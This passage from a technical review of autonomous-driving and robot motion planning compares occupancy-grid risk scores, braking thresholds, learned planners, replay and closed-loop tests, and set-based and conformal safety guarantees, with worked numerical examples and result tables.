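P(occupied) · (w_death · p_death + w_severe · p_severe + w_slight · p_slight).

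The weights *w* set how much each injury counts and can differ between road users. For example, they can give priority to pedestrians and cyclists or to the ego vehicle's occupants. Serafim Guardini and colleagues leave the choice of weights to manufacturers and governments. Their tests show that the map changes with different speeds, road users and weights, but they don't show that using the map would reduce injuries.

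Their estimate of the impact speed is also too high when the car has time to brake. They subtract the speed that full braking would remove within the TTC. If the TTC assumes constant speed, as it usually does, this ignores the extra time a braking car takes to reach the obstacle. By their formula, a car that could brake to a stop just before a stationary obstacle would hit it at half its current speed.

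Finally, they rescale each map so that its highest value is 1. This works for choosing between paths in one scene, but the values can't be used to trigger braking, because a single distant car on an otherwise empty road gets the maximum value. Their map starts from a grid of the present scene. A predicted grid could replace it, but it would have to record the type of road user in each cell.

*Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026) models severity in more detail than earlier work by letting it depend on how the vehicles hit each other. The paper also allows for uncertainty in position, direction and speed.

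In some work, "risk" in a grid means neither injury nor probability. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Driving on Registers, Reasoning on Risk*, add "risk-aware occupancy" to a driving model that proposes 64 trajectories and chooses one. To train it, they label recorded scenes at 12 moments, half a second apart. The cells under a vehicle, pedestrian or bicycle at step *k* get the value

min(1, 1 − 0.05k + 0.05s/√2),

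where *s* is a measure of speed that equals 1 for a car driving straight along the grid at 20 m/s. One second ahead, a parked car has a value of 0.90 and a car at 20 m/s has 0.94. After 5.5 seconds, the parked car's value is 0.45. A truck and a child moving at the same speed get the same value. The label mainly reflects how far away the moment is in time, not how much harm a collision would do.

These risk grids still help the model choose a path. On NAVSIM, a benchmark that combines collisions, TTC, progress, comfort and other measures into one score, the model scored 0.937 without the grids and 0.951 with grids built from the recorded movements of other road users. With grids predicted from sensor data, it scored 0.940, so less than a quarter of the gain remained.

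Even with the true grids, most of the improvement came from better progress along the route. The score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose only from 99.0% to 99.3%. Chen and colleagues also found that the highest or average risk along a trajectory had almost no correlation with its benchmark score, so the model had to learn a more complicated way to use the risk values.

### From a score to the brakes

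Both kinds of error are costly for a braking system. If braking for no reason costs *F* and failing to brake before a crash costs *M*, braking is the better choice when

p > F / (F + M),

where *p* is the collision probability. If a missed activation is 50 times as bad as a false one, the threshold is about 2%. This assumes that braking prevents the crash and that *p* is calibrated. With a threshold of 0.2, the 2016 score would not trigger the brakes in the scene with ten movements, although the collision probability is 0.9.

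A low threshold is hard to use because dangerous moments are rare. A system that checks the scene ten times a second makes 36 million decisions in 1,000 hours of driving. If only one in a million is a false activation, the car makes 36 unnecessary emergency stops. Each could cause a rear-end collision, and drivers may switch the system off.

Waiting can reduce false activations with little downside. With the stationary car 40 metres ahead, the system has 2.1 seconds before it needs full braking, and the driver will probably brake in that time. The system should therefore check both the collision probability and the time left to brake. Westhofen and colleagues list several thresholds for this time. One study treated braking as a workable fallback only if at least 0.4 seconds remained, and people in another study found 0.6 seconds critical.

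The remaining time can also jump from a fraction of a second to infinity if the other car turns slightly and the predicted collision disappears. A probability based on many futures would usually change more gradually.

In the United States, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 is meant to make such systems compulsory. The amended rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), requires automatic emergency braking, including for pedestrians, and forward collision warnings on all new light vehicles. The road safety regulator, NHTSA, set a deadline of September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. The standard tests how a car performs in specified situations, such as a pedestrian crossing from behind an obstruction.

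The rule may not take effect in this form. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, asked a federal court to review it, and NHTSA postponed the amendment's effective date in January 2025, in a notice of the same title (2025). In April 2026, Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) wrote in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that the litigation and a freeze by the Trump administration had left carmakers unsure whether, when and in what form the rule would apply.

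### Choosing scenes for tests

Tests have to show that a system brakes when necessary and rarely otherwise. Nadarajan and Botsch proposed grouping test scenes by their predicted grids. Engineers could then represent each group by a single augmented occupancy grid. Nadarajan and Botsch did not test this in their 2016 paper, but Kruber, Wurst and Botsch later grouped traffic scenes for the same purpose.

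Grouping by predicted grids could put very different dangers in the same group. The two drivers on the five-cell road have identical grids, so they would be grouped together, even though one can be more likely to hit the ego vehicle.

Engineers can also use a criticality score to search for dangerous scenes. In an example by Westhofen and colleagues, one car turns left across the path of an oncoming car. A computer simulates the scene with many different starting conditions and scores each version. It then fits a model to the scores and uses the model to find the most critical combinations of starting conditions. The search can find only the dangers that the score reflects. For example, TTC would be infinite for many versions of this scene, and the 2016 grid score could rank a version with a 90% chance of collision below one with a 20% chance.

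## How is a safe path chosen?

To avoid a collision, a system has to compare the trajectories that the ego vehicle could follow. In 2017, Nadarajan and colleagues proposed a rule for doing this with predicted grids. At each forecast moment, the system adds up the probabilities of all the cells that a trajectory covers. It then judges each trajectory by its worst moment and chooses the one whose worst moment is least bad:

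min over *u* of ( max over *t* of c(u, t) ),

where *c*(*u*, *t*) is the sum for trajectory *u* at moment *t*. Nadarajan and colleagues were still analysing the rule when they wrote the paper, and they reported no test of it.

Suppose, for simplicity, that two trajectories each cover a single cell at each of three moments.

| Trajectory | First moment | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
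| A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Under this rule, the system picks A whether or not A's three risks are independent, because the grids are the same in both cases. If the risks are independent, for example because three different pedestrians might step out, the probability of hitting at least one is 1 − 0.7³ = 0.66, and B is much safer. If all three come from one possible event, such as a car pulling out and staying in the way, A's collision probability is only 0.30, and A is the right choice.

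Adding up cell probabilities causes another error when vehicles are modeled at their real size. Suppose one trajectory crosses two cells of a car that will be there with probability 0.5, and another crosses 20 cells of a car that will be there with probability 0.1. The sums are 1 and 2, so the system chooses the first trajectory, although it is five times as likely to cause a collision. The sum is the expected number of cells in which the vehicles overlap, so it depends on the size of the overlap as well as the probability of a collision.

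The rule also checks a path only at the forecast moments. If the only grids are for one and two seconds ahead, a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres between them, and more than 9 metres of road between its two footprints go unchecked. The rule also doesn't measure progress, so stopping on an empty stretch of road will often have the lowest sum, which is acceptable in an emergency but not in ordinary driving.

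### Growing a path from random steps

The rule needs trajectories to compare. In 2018, Nadarajan and colleagues suggested combining predicted grids with a rapidly-exploring random tree, or RRT. This algorithm grows a branching set of paths from the vehicle's present position. *SAFE--MA--RRT* (2025), a paper on planning for several robots, describes the standard loop:

1. Pick a random state, such as a position on the road.
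2. Find the nearest point already in the tree.
3. Take a short step from that point towards the random state.
4. Add the new point to the tree if the step doesn't cross a static obstacle.

Because the random states fall everywhere, the tree soon spreads into open space and finds paths around obstacles that a fixed list of manoeuvres might miss. But a car can't follow an arbitrary zigzag, so a closed-loop version of the algorithm treats each branch as a reference path and simulates how a car with its steering controller would follow it. The planner checks and scores the simulated movement instead of the branch. Botsch has worked with Amit Chaulwar on such a version for vehicle safety.

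In *Sampling-based Algorithms for Optimal Motion Planning Using Closed-loop Prediction* (2016), the simulated vehicle steers towards a point just ahead on the reference path. The algorithm quickly finds one long path, then replaces it whenever a new reference path leads to a better simulated drive. The published example ran for 1,500 rounds.

To use predicted grids, the planner has to store an arrival time with each point and check the grid for that time. The fourth step also becomes harder, because each cell now has a probability of being occupied instead of being either free or blocked. If the planner accepts any point with an occupancy probability of up to 0.05, a branch with ten points at 0.05 each passes every check. Its total risk can range from 0.05 to 0.50, depending on how much the ten risks overlap.

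A planner with access to the motion hypotheses could avoid this uncertainty. It could record at each point which hypotheses have already led to a collision on the branch, and add only the probabilities of new ones. For one road user with 1,200 hypotheses, this record takes one bit per hypothesis, or 150 bytes per point.

### Scoring many candidates

On an ordinary road, most sensible trajectories follow a lane, so random exploration wastes much of its computation. Another group of planners generates a set of plausible trajectories, calculates a penalty for each and follows the one with the lowest penalty. An early example, the Neural Motion Planner of 2019, learned to use sensor data to assign a penalty to being at each place and time. It also detected other road users, but only as a side task in training, so the chosen trajectory could contradict its detections.

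Sadat, Casas and colleagues (2020), in *Perceive, Predict, and Plan*, made the forecast part of the cost. Their model, P3, predicts occupancy in 40-centimetre cells every half second for five seconds. It keeps separate grids for different kinds of road user, so that an oncoming car can cost more than a parked one. The safety cost of a trajectory is

Σ_t Σ_c [ w_c · o_c(t) + w′_c · o′_c(t) · v(t) ],

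where *o_c*(*t*) is the highest probability for class *c* in any cell under the ego vehicle at moment *t*, *o′_c*(*t*) is the same with a safety margin around the vehicle, and *v*(*t*) is its speed. Further terms penalise breaking traffic rules, harsh braking or steering, and lack of progress.

Sadat and colleagues learn the weights from human driving, adjusting them until the human driver's trajectory scores better than the alternatives. The required margin is larger for alternatives that differ more from the human's trajectory or hit something.

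With equal weights and no speed term, this cost reverses the choice in the earlier example. A's risks at the three moments add up to 0.90 and B's to 0.35, so P3 would choose B. B is the right choice if A's risks are independent, but not if they come from one hypothesis. Because P3 takes the maximum over cells but the sum over moments, its safety cost is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the collision probability.

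The first term, like other risks added up over time, makes fast driving look safer. Sadat and colleagues include the second term to discourage high speed where occupancy is uncertain. But a car at half the speed spends twice as long passing a stationary danger, so the second term adds up to about the same at either speed. Other terms can still favour slowing down, but the safety cost alone is lower for the faster pass.

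In recorded traffic, 1.8% of P3's plans led to a collision within five seconds, compared with 5.2% for the Neural Motion Planner. Sadat and colleagues also ran P3 in 80 simulated scenes in which one or two initially hidden vehicles drove into the ego vehicle's path without giving way. P3 crashed in 9.8% of runs, while a version that planned with predicted trajectories instead of occupancy crashed in 18.5%. If each scene ran once, that is about 8 crashes against 15. The difference favours occupancy, but there were too few crashes for it to be conclusive.

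P3's grids don't show how fast anything is moving, so the planner can't tell whether the car ahead is stationary or travelling at the same speed. Casas, Sadat and Urtasun (2021), in *MP3*, added motion to each cell and used it for a following-distance cost. For every cell ahead, the planner assumes that whatever is there brakes hard and that the ego vehicle brakes comfortably, then penalises any shortfall in the gap. Ignoring reaction time, the gap needed is

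v² / (2b) − v_o² / (2b_o),

where *v* and *v_o* are the two speeds and *b* and *b_o* the two rates of braking. At 20 m/s, with comfortable braking of 4 m/s² and hard braking of 9 m/s², it is 28 metres behind a moving car and 50 metres behind a stationary one.

Both models predict the whole grid, although the candidates use only a small part of it. For each kind of road user, P3 predicts 770,000 cells, covering 140 by 80 metres at 11 moments. *QuAD* (Biswas, Casas and colleagues, 2024) instead generates the candidates first, then queries a network for the occupancy probability only at points under and around them. Many candidates pass close to one another, so the planner rounds the points to a grid and removes duplicates, which cuts the number of lookups from millions to tens of thousands.

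QuAD's collision cost again takes the highest probability under the vehicle at each moment, but it uses a running total of these values, so an early risk counts again at later moments. This makes sense because the vehicle has less time to respond to an early danger. Two other terms penalise driving close to others, one for the space ahead and behind, and one for the sides.

Biswas and colleagues tested QuAD on simulated motorways in about 200 difficult scenes, such as cut-ins and merges.

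| Planner | Reached its goal | Collided | Average progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert driver | 91.6% | 0% | 454 m |
| QuAD | 84.7% | 2.1% | 431 m |
| P3 | 76.3% | 6.8% | 436 m |
| Planner using occupancy flow | 60.5% | 30.5% | 385 m |
| Neural Motion Planner | 51.6% | 14.2% | 338 m |

QuAD had about 4 crashes, compared with 13 or 14 for P3. The distance cars travel may explain part of the difference. A car at 30 m/s covers 150 metres in five seconds, and a convolutional network can only predict correctly where the car will be if the network connects places that far apart. QuAD's network can use information from any part of the scene to predict each point.

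### Pushing a planned path away from traffic

A planner can also start from one trajectory and adjust it. UniAD, which Yihan Hu and colleagues presented in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (2023), first has a network propose a trajectory τ̂ from camera images. It then searches for a nearby trajectory τ that minimises

λ₁ · ‖τ − τ̂‖² + λ₂ · Σ_t Σ_cells exp(−d² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π)),

where *d* is the distance from the planned position at moment *t* to a cell that the forecast marks as occupied. Only cells within a few metres count. The first term holds the path close to the proposal, and the second pushes it away from traffic. With σ = 1 metre, a cell one metre away pushes up the cost about 55 times as much as one three metres away.

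This takes little computation because the optimiser follows the slope of the objective function instead of scoring many candidates, but it usually ends up at the nearest low point. If the proposal passes a cyclist on the wrong side, the adjustment may widen the gap but leave the path on that side. UniAD also reduces the forecast to occupied and free cells before this step, so a possible future below the cut-off doesn't affect the path. Steppich and Gerdts's smoothed risk maps suit the same kind of optimiser and keep the smaller risks.

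### Replayed recordings and closed-loop tests

Researchers test planners in two main ways. In a replay test, the model receives recorded sensor data and plans a few seconds ahead. The tester then compares the plan with where everyone went. The next plan starts from the human driver's recorded position, whatever the model planned before. In a closed-loop test, a simulator carries out the plan, and the model has to continue from wherever that leaves the car.

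If a model drifts 20 centimetres sideways every second, its error in a three-second replay never exceeds 60 centimetres. In a closed loop, the car is two metres off course after ten seconds, in a position that no human driver in the training data was ever in.

Casas and colleagues ran the same models through both kinds of test. Their simulation had 164 difficult scenes of 18 seconds each. Other vehicles repeated their recorded movements until the ego vehicle's behaviour affected them, and a car-following model then controlled them. A run succeeded if the ego vehicle stayed on its route, kept to its side of the road and hit nothing.

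| Model | Replay: distance from human driver after 3 s | Replay: collisions within 5 s | Closed loop: successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 1.36 m | 9.5% | 0% |
| Imitation with route commands | 1.38 m | 10.2% | 0% |
| Neural Motion Planner with route commands | 1.62 m | 5.5% | 21.3% |
| MP3 | 1.71 m | 2.1% | 74.4% |
| Neural Motion Planner | 1.75 m | 5.2% | 22.6% |
| Trajectory classification | 2.02 m | 7.0% | 12.8% |

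The model that best matched the human driver in replay completed none of the simulated scenes, so similarity to the human driver is a poor guide to driving ability. The replay collision rate was a much better guide. It ranked the models in the same order as the closed-loop test, apart from the two imitation models, which both failed every run. Casas and colleagues still regard replay as a secondary test, because a car that always starts from an expert's position seldom leaves the road.

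Collision rates in replay have since become much lower, which makes them less informative. On nuScenes recordings, UniAD's average collision rate is 0.12%. In Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short simulated routes, it completed only 16.4% of the routes, according to the comparison in *OccWAM*. The two tests use different roads and sensors, so replay alone doesn't explain the gap, but a model that almost never collides in replay can still fail most routes in closed-loop simulation.

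A low collision rate in replay shows that plans made from real sensor data avoid the places where real road users went, and a high rate is a clear warning. But most recorded driving is uneventful, so a model can do well by continuing at its present speed. On nuScenes, the positions planned by VAD, another camera-based model, are on average 0.72 metres from the human driver's. The distance falls to 0.37 metres when VAD is given the ego vehicle's speed and other motion data, although these add no information about the traffic.

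Replay can also miscount collisions, because the recorded traffic doesn't react to the model's car. If the model's car brakes earlier than the human driver did, the recorded car behind drives straight through it, and the cautious plan counts as a crash. If the model's car pulls out in front of someone, the recorded driver doesn't brake, though a real driver might.

Even at a collision rate of 0.1%, a car that makes two plans a second would make about seven colliding plans an hour. Later plans would correct many of them, but a replay test can't show how many.

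### Forecasting and planning together

Most of the planners described so far finish the forecast before choosing a path. Drive-OccWorld, which Yu Yang and colleagues presented in *Driving in the Occupancy World* (2025), instead predicts how the scene would develop under different ego-vehicle actions and picks the trajectory with the lowest occupancy cost. This cost penalises trajectories that come close to road users or leave the drivable surface, and includes a learned term.

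*RiskWorld* (Zeng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares Drive-OccWorld with UniAD in nuScenes replay. Drive-OccWorld's trajectories were on average 0.47 metres from the human driver's, compared with 0.69 metres for UniAD. Its average collision rate was 0.11%, almost the same as UniAD's 0.12%. The comparison gives no running time for Drive-OccWorld, but making a new forecast for every action is likely to take a lot of computation, because the amount grows with the number of actions.

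*OccWAM* uses flow matching to generate the forecast and the trajectory together. One part of the network handles occupancy, another handles the car's movement, and the two exchange information at every layer. The first stage works in a fixed frame centred on the car's present position. The second re-centres the predicted scene on the car's future positions along its planned path, then corrects both the scene and the path.

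Training adds a penalty when the path leaves the road or overlaps predicted obstacles. The model could reduce this penalty by deleting obstacles from the forecast instead of changing the path, so the designers let the penalty adjust only the path.

On Bench2Drive, OccWAM successfully completed 77.3% of the routes (170), compared with 74.1% (163) for AutoMoT+, the next best model in the comparison. This difference could be due to chance. Using only the first stage's path lowered OccWAM's success rate to 73.6%.

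In nuScenes replay, OccWAM's average collision rate was 0.07%, the same as two other models. The rate rose to 0.23% when the researchers stopped the path planner from using the predicted occupancy, so the trained model relies on the forecast. They didn't retrain the model without the forecast, so the result doesn't show whether planning needs one. The paper gives no running time, but each of the two stages needs only one pass through the main network, which should help keep it short.

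### Replacing a plan only when the forecast calls for it

RiskWorld, a system by Zeng and colleagues, uses its forecast to check a plan it has already made. It starts with 12 candidate paths, each lasting three seconds. Ten come from patterns in human driving, and two are slower alternatives. The model first picks the best path based only on the present scene. It then makes a single forecast and checks all 12 paths against it.

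For each candidate, the model finds the highest occupancy under the ego vehicle at each future moment, ρ_forecast. It compares this with ρ_now, the value if the present scene stayed frozen. The collision score rises only if the forecast is worse:

b = β · γ · tanh(‖δE‖ / √d) · max(0, ρ_forecast − ρ_now).

Here δE is the difference, across *d* learned features, between the forecast and the frozen scene, γ is a learned factor, and β is a fixed one. The model adds *b* to the original score *c* and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1 with the function 1 / (1 + e^−(c+b)). For example, if *c* is −3, the result is 0.05 when *b* is 0 and 0.12 when *b* is 1.

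The model keeps the trajectory it first chose unless that trajectory's risk rises by more than a set margin or crosses a threshold. A replacement must be no worse on any of four risk measures and clearly better on at least one. Its predicted distance from what a human would do must also stay within set limits. If no replacement qualifies, the model keeps the original trajectory, so these conditions can't guarantee that the car avoids a collision.

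| Version or model | Average collision rate | Collision rate, 3 s | Average distance from human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present scene only | 0.12% | 0.17% | 0.40 m |
| RiskWorld without predicted motion | 0.12% | 0.18% | 0.40 m |
| RiskWorld | 0.09% | 0.14% | 0.40 m |
| ResWorld | 0.07% | 0.16% | 0.35 m |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.08% | 0.16% | 0.57 m |

RiskWorld has the lowest collision rate at three seconds, but the differences are tiny. The test covers 5,119 recorded moments with six checks each, or about 30,700 checks, so the three-second rates correspond to roughly 43 overlaps for RiskWorld, 49 for ResWorld and 52 for the version that uses only the present. One bad plan can cause several overlaps, so a few scenes may account for the whole difference.

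RiskWorld also receives the true positions of other road users from the dataset's annotations, whereas ResWorld and DiffusionDrive rely on cameras. Comparing versions of RiskWorld with each other is fairer, since they all have the same input. This comparison suggests that the forecast helps a little and that predicted motion is the useful part. Zeng and colleagues tested the model only in replay and leave closed-loop planning to future work.

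RiskWorld has a clearer advantage in computing time. It runs 11.5 times a second on one high-end graphics card, compared with 1.8 for UniAD. Because all candidate paths share one forecast, going from one candidate to 24 raises the running time only from 44.2 to 45.2 milliseconds, not counting the processing of camera images. But sharing a forecast also means that the predicted traffic behaves the same way whatever the ego vehicle does.

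### Planning in space and time on robots

Mobile robots in crowded corridors face a similar problem at lower speed. Robot planners often merge all the predicted grids into one static map, which *FORTE* criticises for discarding when each space will be occupied. In the merged map, a person half a metre wide who walks one metre across a two-metre-wide corridor blocks three quarters of its width, although they never take up more than a quarter at once.

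FORTE predicts ten grids, a tenth of a second apart, with 10-centimetre cells. The planner searches for paths to several points ahead and keeps one for each way around the obstacles, such as passing a person on the left or on the right. It estimates when the robot will reach each point on a path and reads the grid for that time. The arrival-time cost is the sum of these occupancy values:

J_arr = Σ_j o(p_j, at the time the robot reaches p_j).

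A second cost depends on whether someone is coming towards the robot. The planner looks for the time at which occupancy peaks at each point on the path. If it peaks first at a distant point and then at a nearer one, something is approaching. For each such pair of peaks, the planner adds

ρ · (−tanh v),

where ρ is the average occupancy at the two peaks and *v* is the speed of the movement along the path, negative for anything approaching. With ρ = 0.8 and an approach at 1 m/s, the cost rises by 0.61. If the person is walking away at the same speed, it falls by 0.61. This steers the robot into space that is about to clear. However, a person walking away can also cancel out a real danger elsewhere on the path, because the planner adds everything into one total.

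The researchers simulated each method 50 times in each of six scenes with pedestrians. The four versions used the same controller for the robot's immediate movements.

| Forecast | How the planner chooses a path | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| SCOPE++ | Ordinary path search | 29.7% |
| FORTE | Ordinary path search | 56.0% |
| FORTE | Arrival time | 68.0% |
| FORTE | Arrival time and direction | 86.3% |

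Better forecasts and better use of them contributed about equally. The direction cost mattered most in a scene where people walked both towards and away from the robot. Without it, the success rate there fell from 80% to 30%.

Choosing a path took 22.2 milliseconds, about the same as the ordinary search (22.5), and the robot planned ten times a second. On a real robot in a corridor with two pedestrians, FORTE succeeded in all five trials and a competing method, SO-SCOPE, in two of five. These results are encouraging, but five trials are too few to measure reliability.

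Two simplifications limit the method. FORTE generates eight possible futures and then averages them into one series of grids, so the planner loses information about which cells would be occupied together in the same future. The forecast also covers only one second, and the paths are as long as the robot could travel in that time at top speed. At half speed, the robot needs two seconds to complete a path, so the planner has to check the second half against the last grid.

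### The cost of caution

A planner can avoid nearly every collision by staying still, so a collision rate means little without a measure of progress. In P3's closed-loop test, the occupancy version drove 5% slower on average than the trajectory version (8.6 m/s instead of 9.1) but crashed about half as often, which is a good tradeoff. In replay, the Neural Motion Planner travelled farther than P3 in five seconds, 31.7 metres compared with 27.6, but collided three times as often.

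A safer planner can also make more progress. MP3 had the fewest collisions of the six models in its replay test and also advanced furthest. FORTE was both safer and faster than HEIGHT, a learned robot planner that tends to wait until the way is clear. Waiting worked in two of the six scenes, where HEIGHT succeeded in at least 80% of runs. In the scene with people walking both ways, it succeeded in only 6% of runs, and those runs averaged 79 seconds, compared with 40 for FORTE.

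Counting the same danger several times can make a planner stop needlessly. Suppose a planner values a metre of progress at 1 and a certain collision at −1,000, and a pedestrian at the kerb has a 2% chance of being in the way throughout the forecast. If the planner counts this risk once, the penalty is 20, so passing is worthwhile if it gains more than 20 metres over stopping. But a slow car may cover the spot at three forecast moments. If the planner adds the risk at each moment, the penalty rises to 60, and it stops for a pedestrian who will almost certainly stay at the kerb. The pedestrian may still be there at the next forecast, so the car may never get past.

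Most of these planners also score each trajectory as if the car had to follow it to the end, even though it can replan a fraction of a second later. A car passing the pedestrian at 5 m/s needs only 1.4 metres to stop at full braking, not counting reaction time, so it could avoid many of the forecast collisions. A planner that ignores the chance to replan will overestimate the risk of moving slowly past, and may stop when slowing down would have been enough. Some systems deal with this by keeping a checked emergency manoeuvre ready while they drive on.

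RiskWorld's conditions for replacing a plan prevent some needless changes, and FORTE keeps its previous path as long as the risk stays below a limit. But RiskWorld's forecast can only raise the estimated risk, as when a car is about to pull into the ego vehicle's path. It can't lower the estimate when a car blocking the path is about to leave, so the planner may keep waiting for space that is already clearing. Zeng and colleagues don't report how often the model replaced a plan or how much progress the vehicle lost as a result.

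## Can a forecast guarantee that a path is safe?

The path with the lowest predicted risk can still lead to a crash. The forecast may be wrong, and a predicted probability of zero may only mean that the training data contained no such case, as with the Ingolstadt forests. Althoff and Magdici (2016), in *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks*, point out that a collision with a calculated probability of zero can still happen.

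Simulating more futures can't guarantee that a path is safe. Althoff, Heß and Gambert argue in *Road Occupancy Prediction of Traffic Participants* that a finite number of simulated futures may leave out the dangerous one. Showing safety through test driving would take too long. Koschi (2021), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning*, cites an estimate that self-driving cars would have to drive about 8 billion kilometres to show that their fatality rate is 20% below that of human drivers. That would take 1,000 cars 12 years of driving day and night.

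### Computing every place a road user could reach

In set-based prediction, engineers state limits on what other road users can do, such as a maximum acceleration, and a program computes every place each of them could reach within those limits. The method doesn't use probabilities. If the ego vehicle's footprint never touches these areas, the vehicle can't collide with anyone who keeps to the limits.

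Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s on a straight road and can brake or accelerate at up to 8 m/s². After *t* seconds, its centre is somewhere between

10t − 4t² and 10t + 4t²

metres ahead of where it started. After one second, that is between 6 and 14 metres. A car 4.5 metres long could therefore cover any part of the road from 3.75 to 16.25 metres.

After two seconds, the formula gives a range of positions from 4 to 36 metres. But a car braking at 8 m/s² stops after 1.25 seconds, at 6.25 metres, and would have to reverse to get back to 4 metres. If the engineers assume that nobody reverses, the nearest possible position stays at 6.25 metres.

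When the car can also steer, the possible positions of its centre form a disk. The middle of the disk moves at the car's present velocity, and its radius is

r = ½ · a · t²,

where *a* is the maximum acceleration. With 8 m/s², the radius is 4 metres after one second and 100 metres after five.

Assumptions based on traffic rules make the sets smaller. Koschi assumes by default that drivers exceed the speed limit by no more than 20%, stay on the road, and change only into lanes that run in their own direction. Without the lane-change rule, the ego vehicle could not safely pass an oncoming car on a two-lane road, because the other driver might swerve into its path at any time. In the example, a speed limit of 50 km/h reduces the furthest position after three seconds from 66 to 47 metres.

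Computing the exact set under all these limits would take too long. Althoff and Magdici instead compute several larger sets, each of which ignores some of the limits, and keep only their overlap. The exact set lies inside each larger set, so it also lies inside the overlap. They do this for whole intervals of time so that they don't miss a collision between two forecast moments.

Leaving out a rule only makes the sets larger and the ego vehicle more cautious, but a limit that is too strict is dangerous because a car can end up outside the set. A car on a dry road can brake at 9 m/s², which in the example would put it at 5.5 metres after one second, half a metre outside the set. Althoff and Magdici allow for 10 m/s², while Koschi's default for cars is 8 m/s².

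Even a correct set can't prevent every crash, because someone may drive into the back of a stationary car. In *Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles with Safety Guarantees* (2021), Breşug therefore aims only to guarantee that the ego vehicle won't cause an accident. (Breşug appears as Magdici in the 2016 paper.) Koschi calls a similar aim "legal safety", which means that the ego vehicle must not collide with anyone who obeys the traffic rules.

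### Always keeping a way out

A disk with a radius of 100 metres would block almost any path, so a system can't check a five-second plan this way. Fail-safe planning avoids the problem by checking only a short piece of the plan and an escape from it:

1. The car already has a checked plan that ends in a safe state, such as standing still in a permitted place.
2. The planner proposes a new path. The system takes the first part of it and adds a fallback, such as braking to a stop.
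3. The system checks both parts against the areas that other road users could reach.
4. If both are clear, the car switches to the new plan. If not, it continues with the old one.

The old plan is still safe in the last step because its check already covered everything other road users were allowed to do in the meantime. The car therefore always has a checked plan, provided it started with one.

In a 2020 paper included in Koschi's thesis, Koschi, Christian Pek, Stefanie Manzinger and Matthias Althoff replanned every 0.6 seconds. At 10 m/s, a car braking at 8 m/s² needs another 1.25 seconds to stop, so the check has to cover 1.85 seconds and the disk's radius is 14 metres instead of 100. At 30 m/s, the check would have to cover 4.35 seconds and the radius would be 76 metres, so much more depends on the traffic rules on a motorway.

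### Tests on recordings and in real cars

Althoff and Magdici tested their sets on recordings of 1,074 vehicles on a Los Angeles motorway. None left its predicted area within two seconds, which supports the assumptions for ordinary motorway traffic. But even if the vehicles were independent, the result would be compatible with about one in 360 leaving its area. The recordings also cover only 45 minutes on one stretch of road.

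Koschi reports a test with a real self-driving BMW, which followed a fixed path through a car park at 2 m/s. The path did not account for pedestrians. When a pedestrian blocked the way, the system could not approve a new plan, so the car carried out its last approved braking manoeuvre and stopped. It drove on once the pedestrian moved away.

In March 2019, another BMW computed the sets during four 17-kilometre drives on public roads around Munich. The researchers had no permission to let the system drive, so they planned the ego vehicle's paths afterwards. In 29,818 planning steps, the system failed to find a new safe path in only a few situations. In one of these, the map didn't show that the ego vehicle had right of way, so the system had to assume that an oncoming car might turn across its lane.

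The table shows how often the assumptions failed on those drives, measured as the share of predictions in which the system had to relax a limit because a road user appeared to have broken it.

| Assumed limit | Share of predictions |
|---|---|
| Motor vehicles accelerate or brake at no more than 8 m/s² | 0.03% |
| Motor vehicles keep to the road and permitted lanes | 2.27% |
| Pedestrians move at no more than 2 m/s | 5.83% |
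| Pedestrians accelerate at no more than 1 m/s² | 6.91% |
| Cyclists keep to the road and permitted lanes | 31.07% |

Koschi attributes most of these cases to measurement errors and gaps in the map rather than to other people's driving, but the guarantee depends on the measurements and the map as well. The limit of 2 m/s for pedestrians is also low, since a running person exceeds it.

When a road user breaks a limit, the system stops applying that limit to them, enlarges their set and looks for a new fallback. Computing the sets for two seconds ahead took about 10 milliseconds on average, so they can be updated many times a second. The complete check, including the search for a fallback, took 177 milliseconds in the 2020 experiments. Fast computation shortens the time without a valid guarantee, but the system can react only after the violation has begun. If no collision-free path is left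 by then, it can only try to make the crash less severe.

A system can also relax a rule in advance. In one of the 2020 experiments, a pedestrian looking at his phone stepped into the road. The researchers had already dropped the rule against jaywalking for him, and the planned path stayed behind him. The experiment shows that the method can handle a jaywalker when the rule has been dropped beforehand, but it doesn't show how a car would recognise one.

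### Regions with measured coverage

Another approach is to learn from recordings where a road user is likely to be, then measure how often real road users stay inside the predicted region. That share is the region's coverage. Conformal prediction, which *SafePath* (2025) applies to navigation with language models, can give almost any forecast a chosen coverage. For a car's predicted position, it works like this:

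1. Train the forecasting model and then leave it unchanged.
2. Run it on, say, 99 recorded scenes that it has never seen, and measure the error in each.
3. Sort the errors. For 90% coverage, take the 90th smallest, which might be 2.4 metres.
4. In a new scene, draw a circle with that radius around the predicted position.

If the new scene comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is therefore no larger than the 90th smallest of the recorded errors at least 90% of the time. This holds even for a poor model, but the circle is larger. But 99.9% coverage requires at least 999 recorded scenes.

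A planner needs the other car to stay inside its region at every moment of the forecast. If ten moments each have a circle with 99% coverage, the chance of staying inside all ten could be as low as 90%. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) uses a single score for each recording that covers all the moments together. One such score is

R = max over t of d(t) / σ(t),

where *d*(*t*) is the error at moment *t* and σ(*t*) is a scale fixed beforehand, which can grow with time. If *q* is the value chosen from the sorted scores, the radius at each moment is *q* · σ(*t*). When there are too few recordings or a prediction is missing, the region becomes the whole plane, and the planner has to treat everywhere as possibly occupied.

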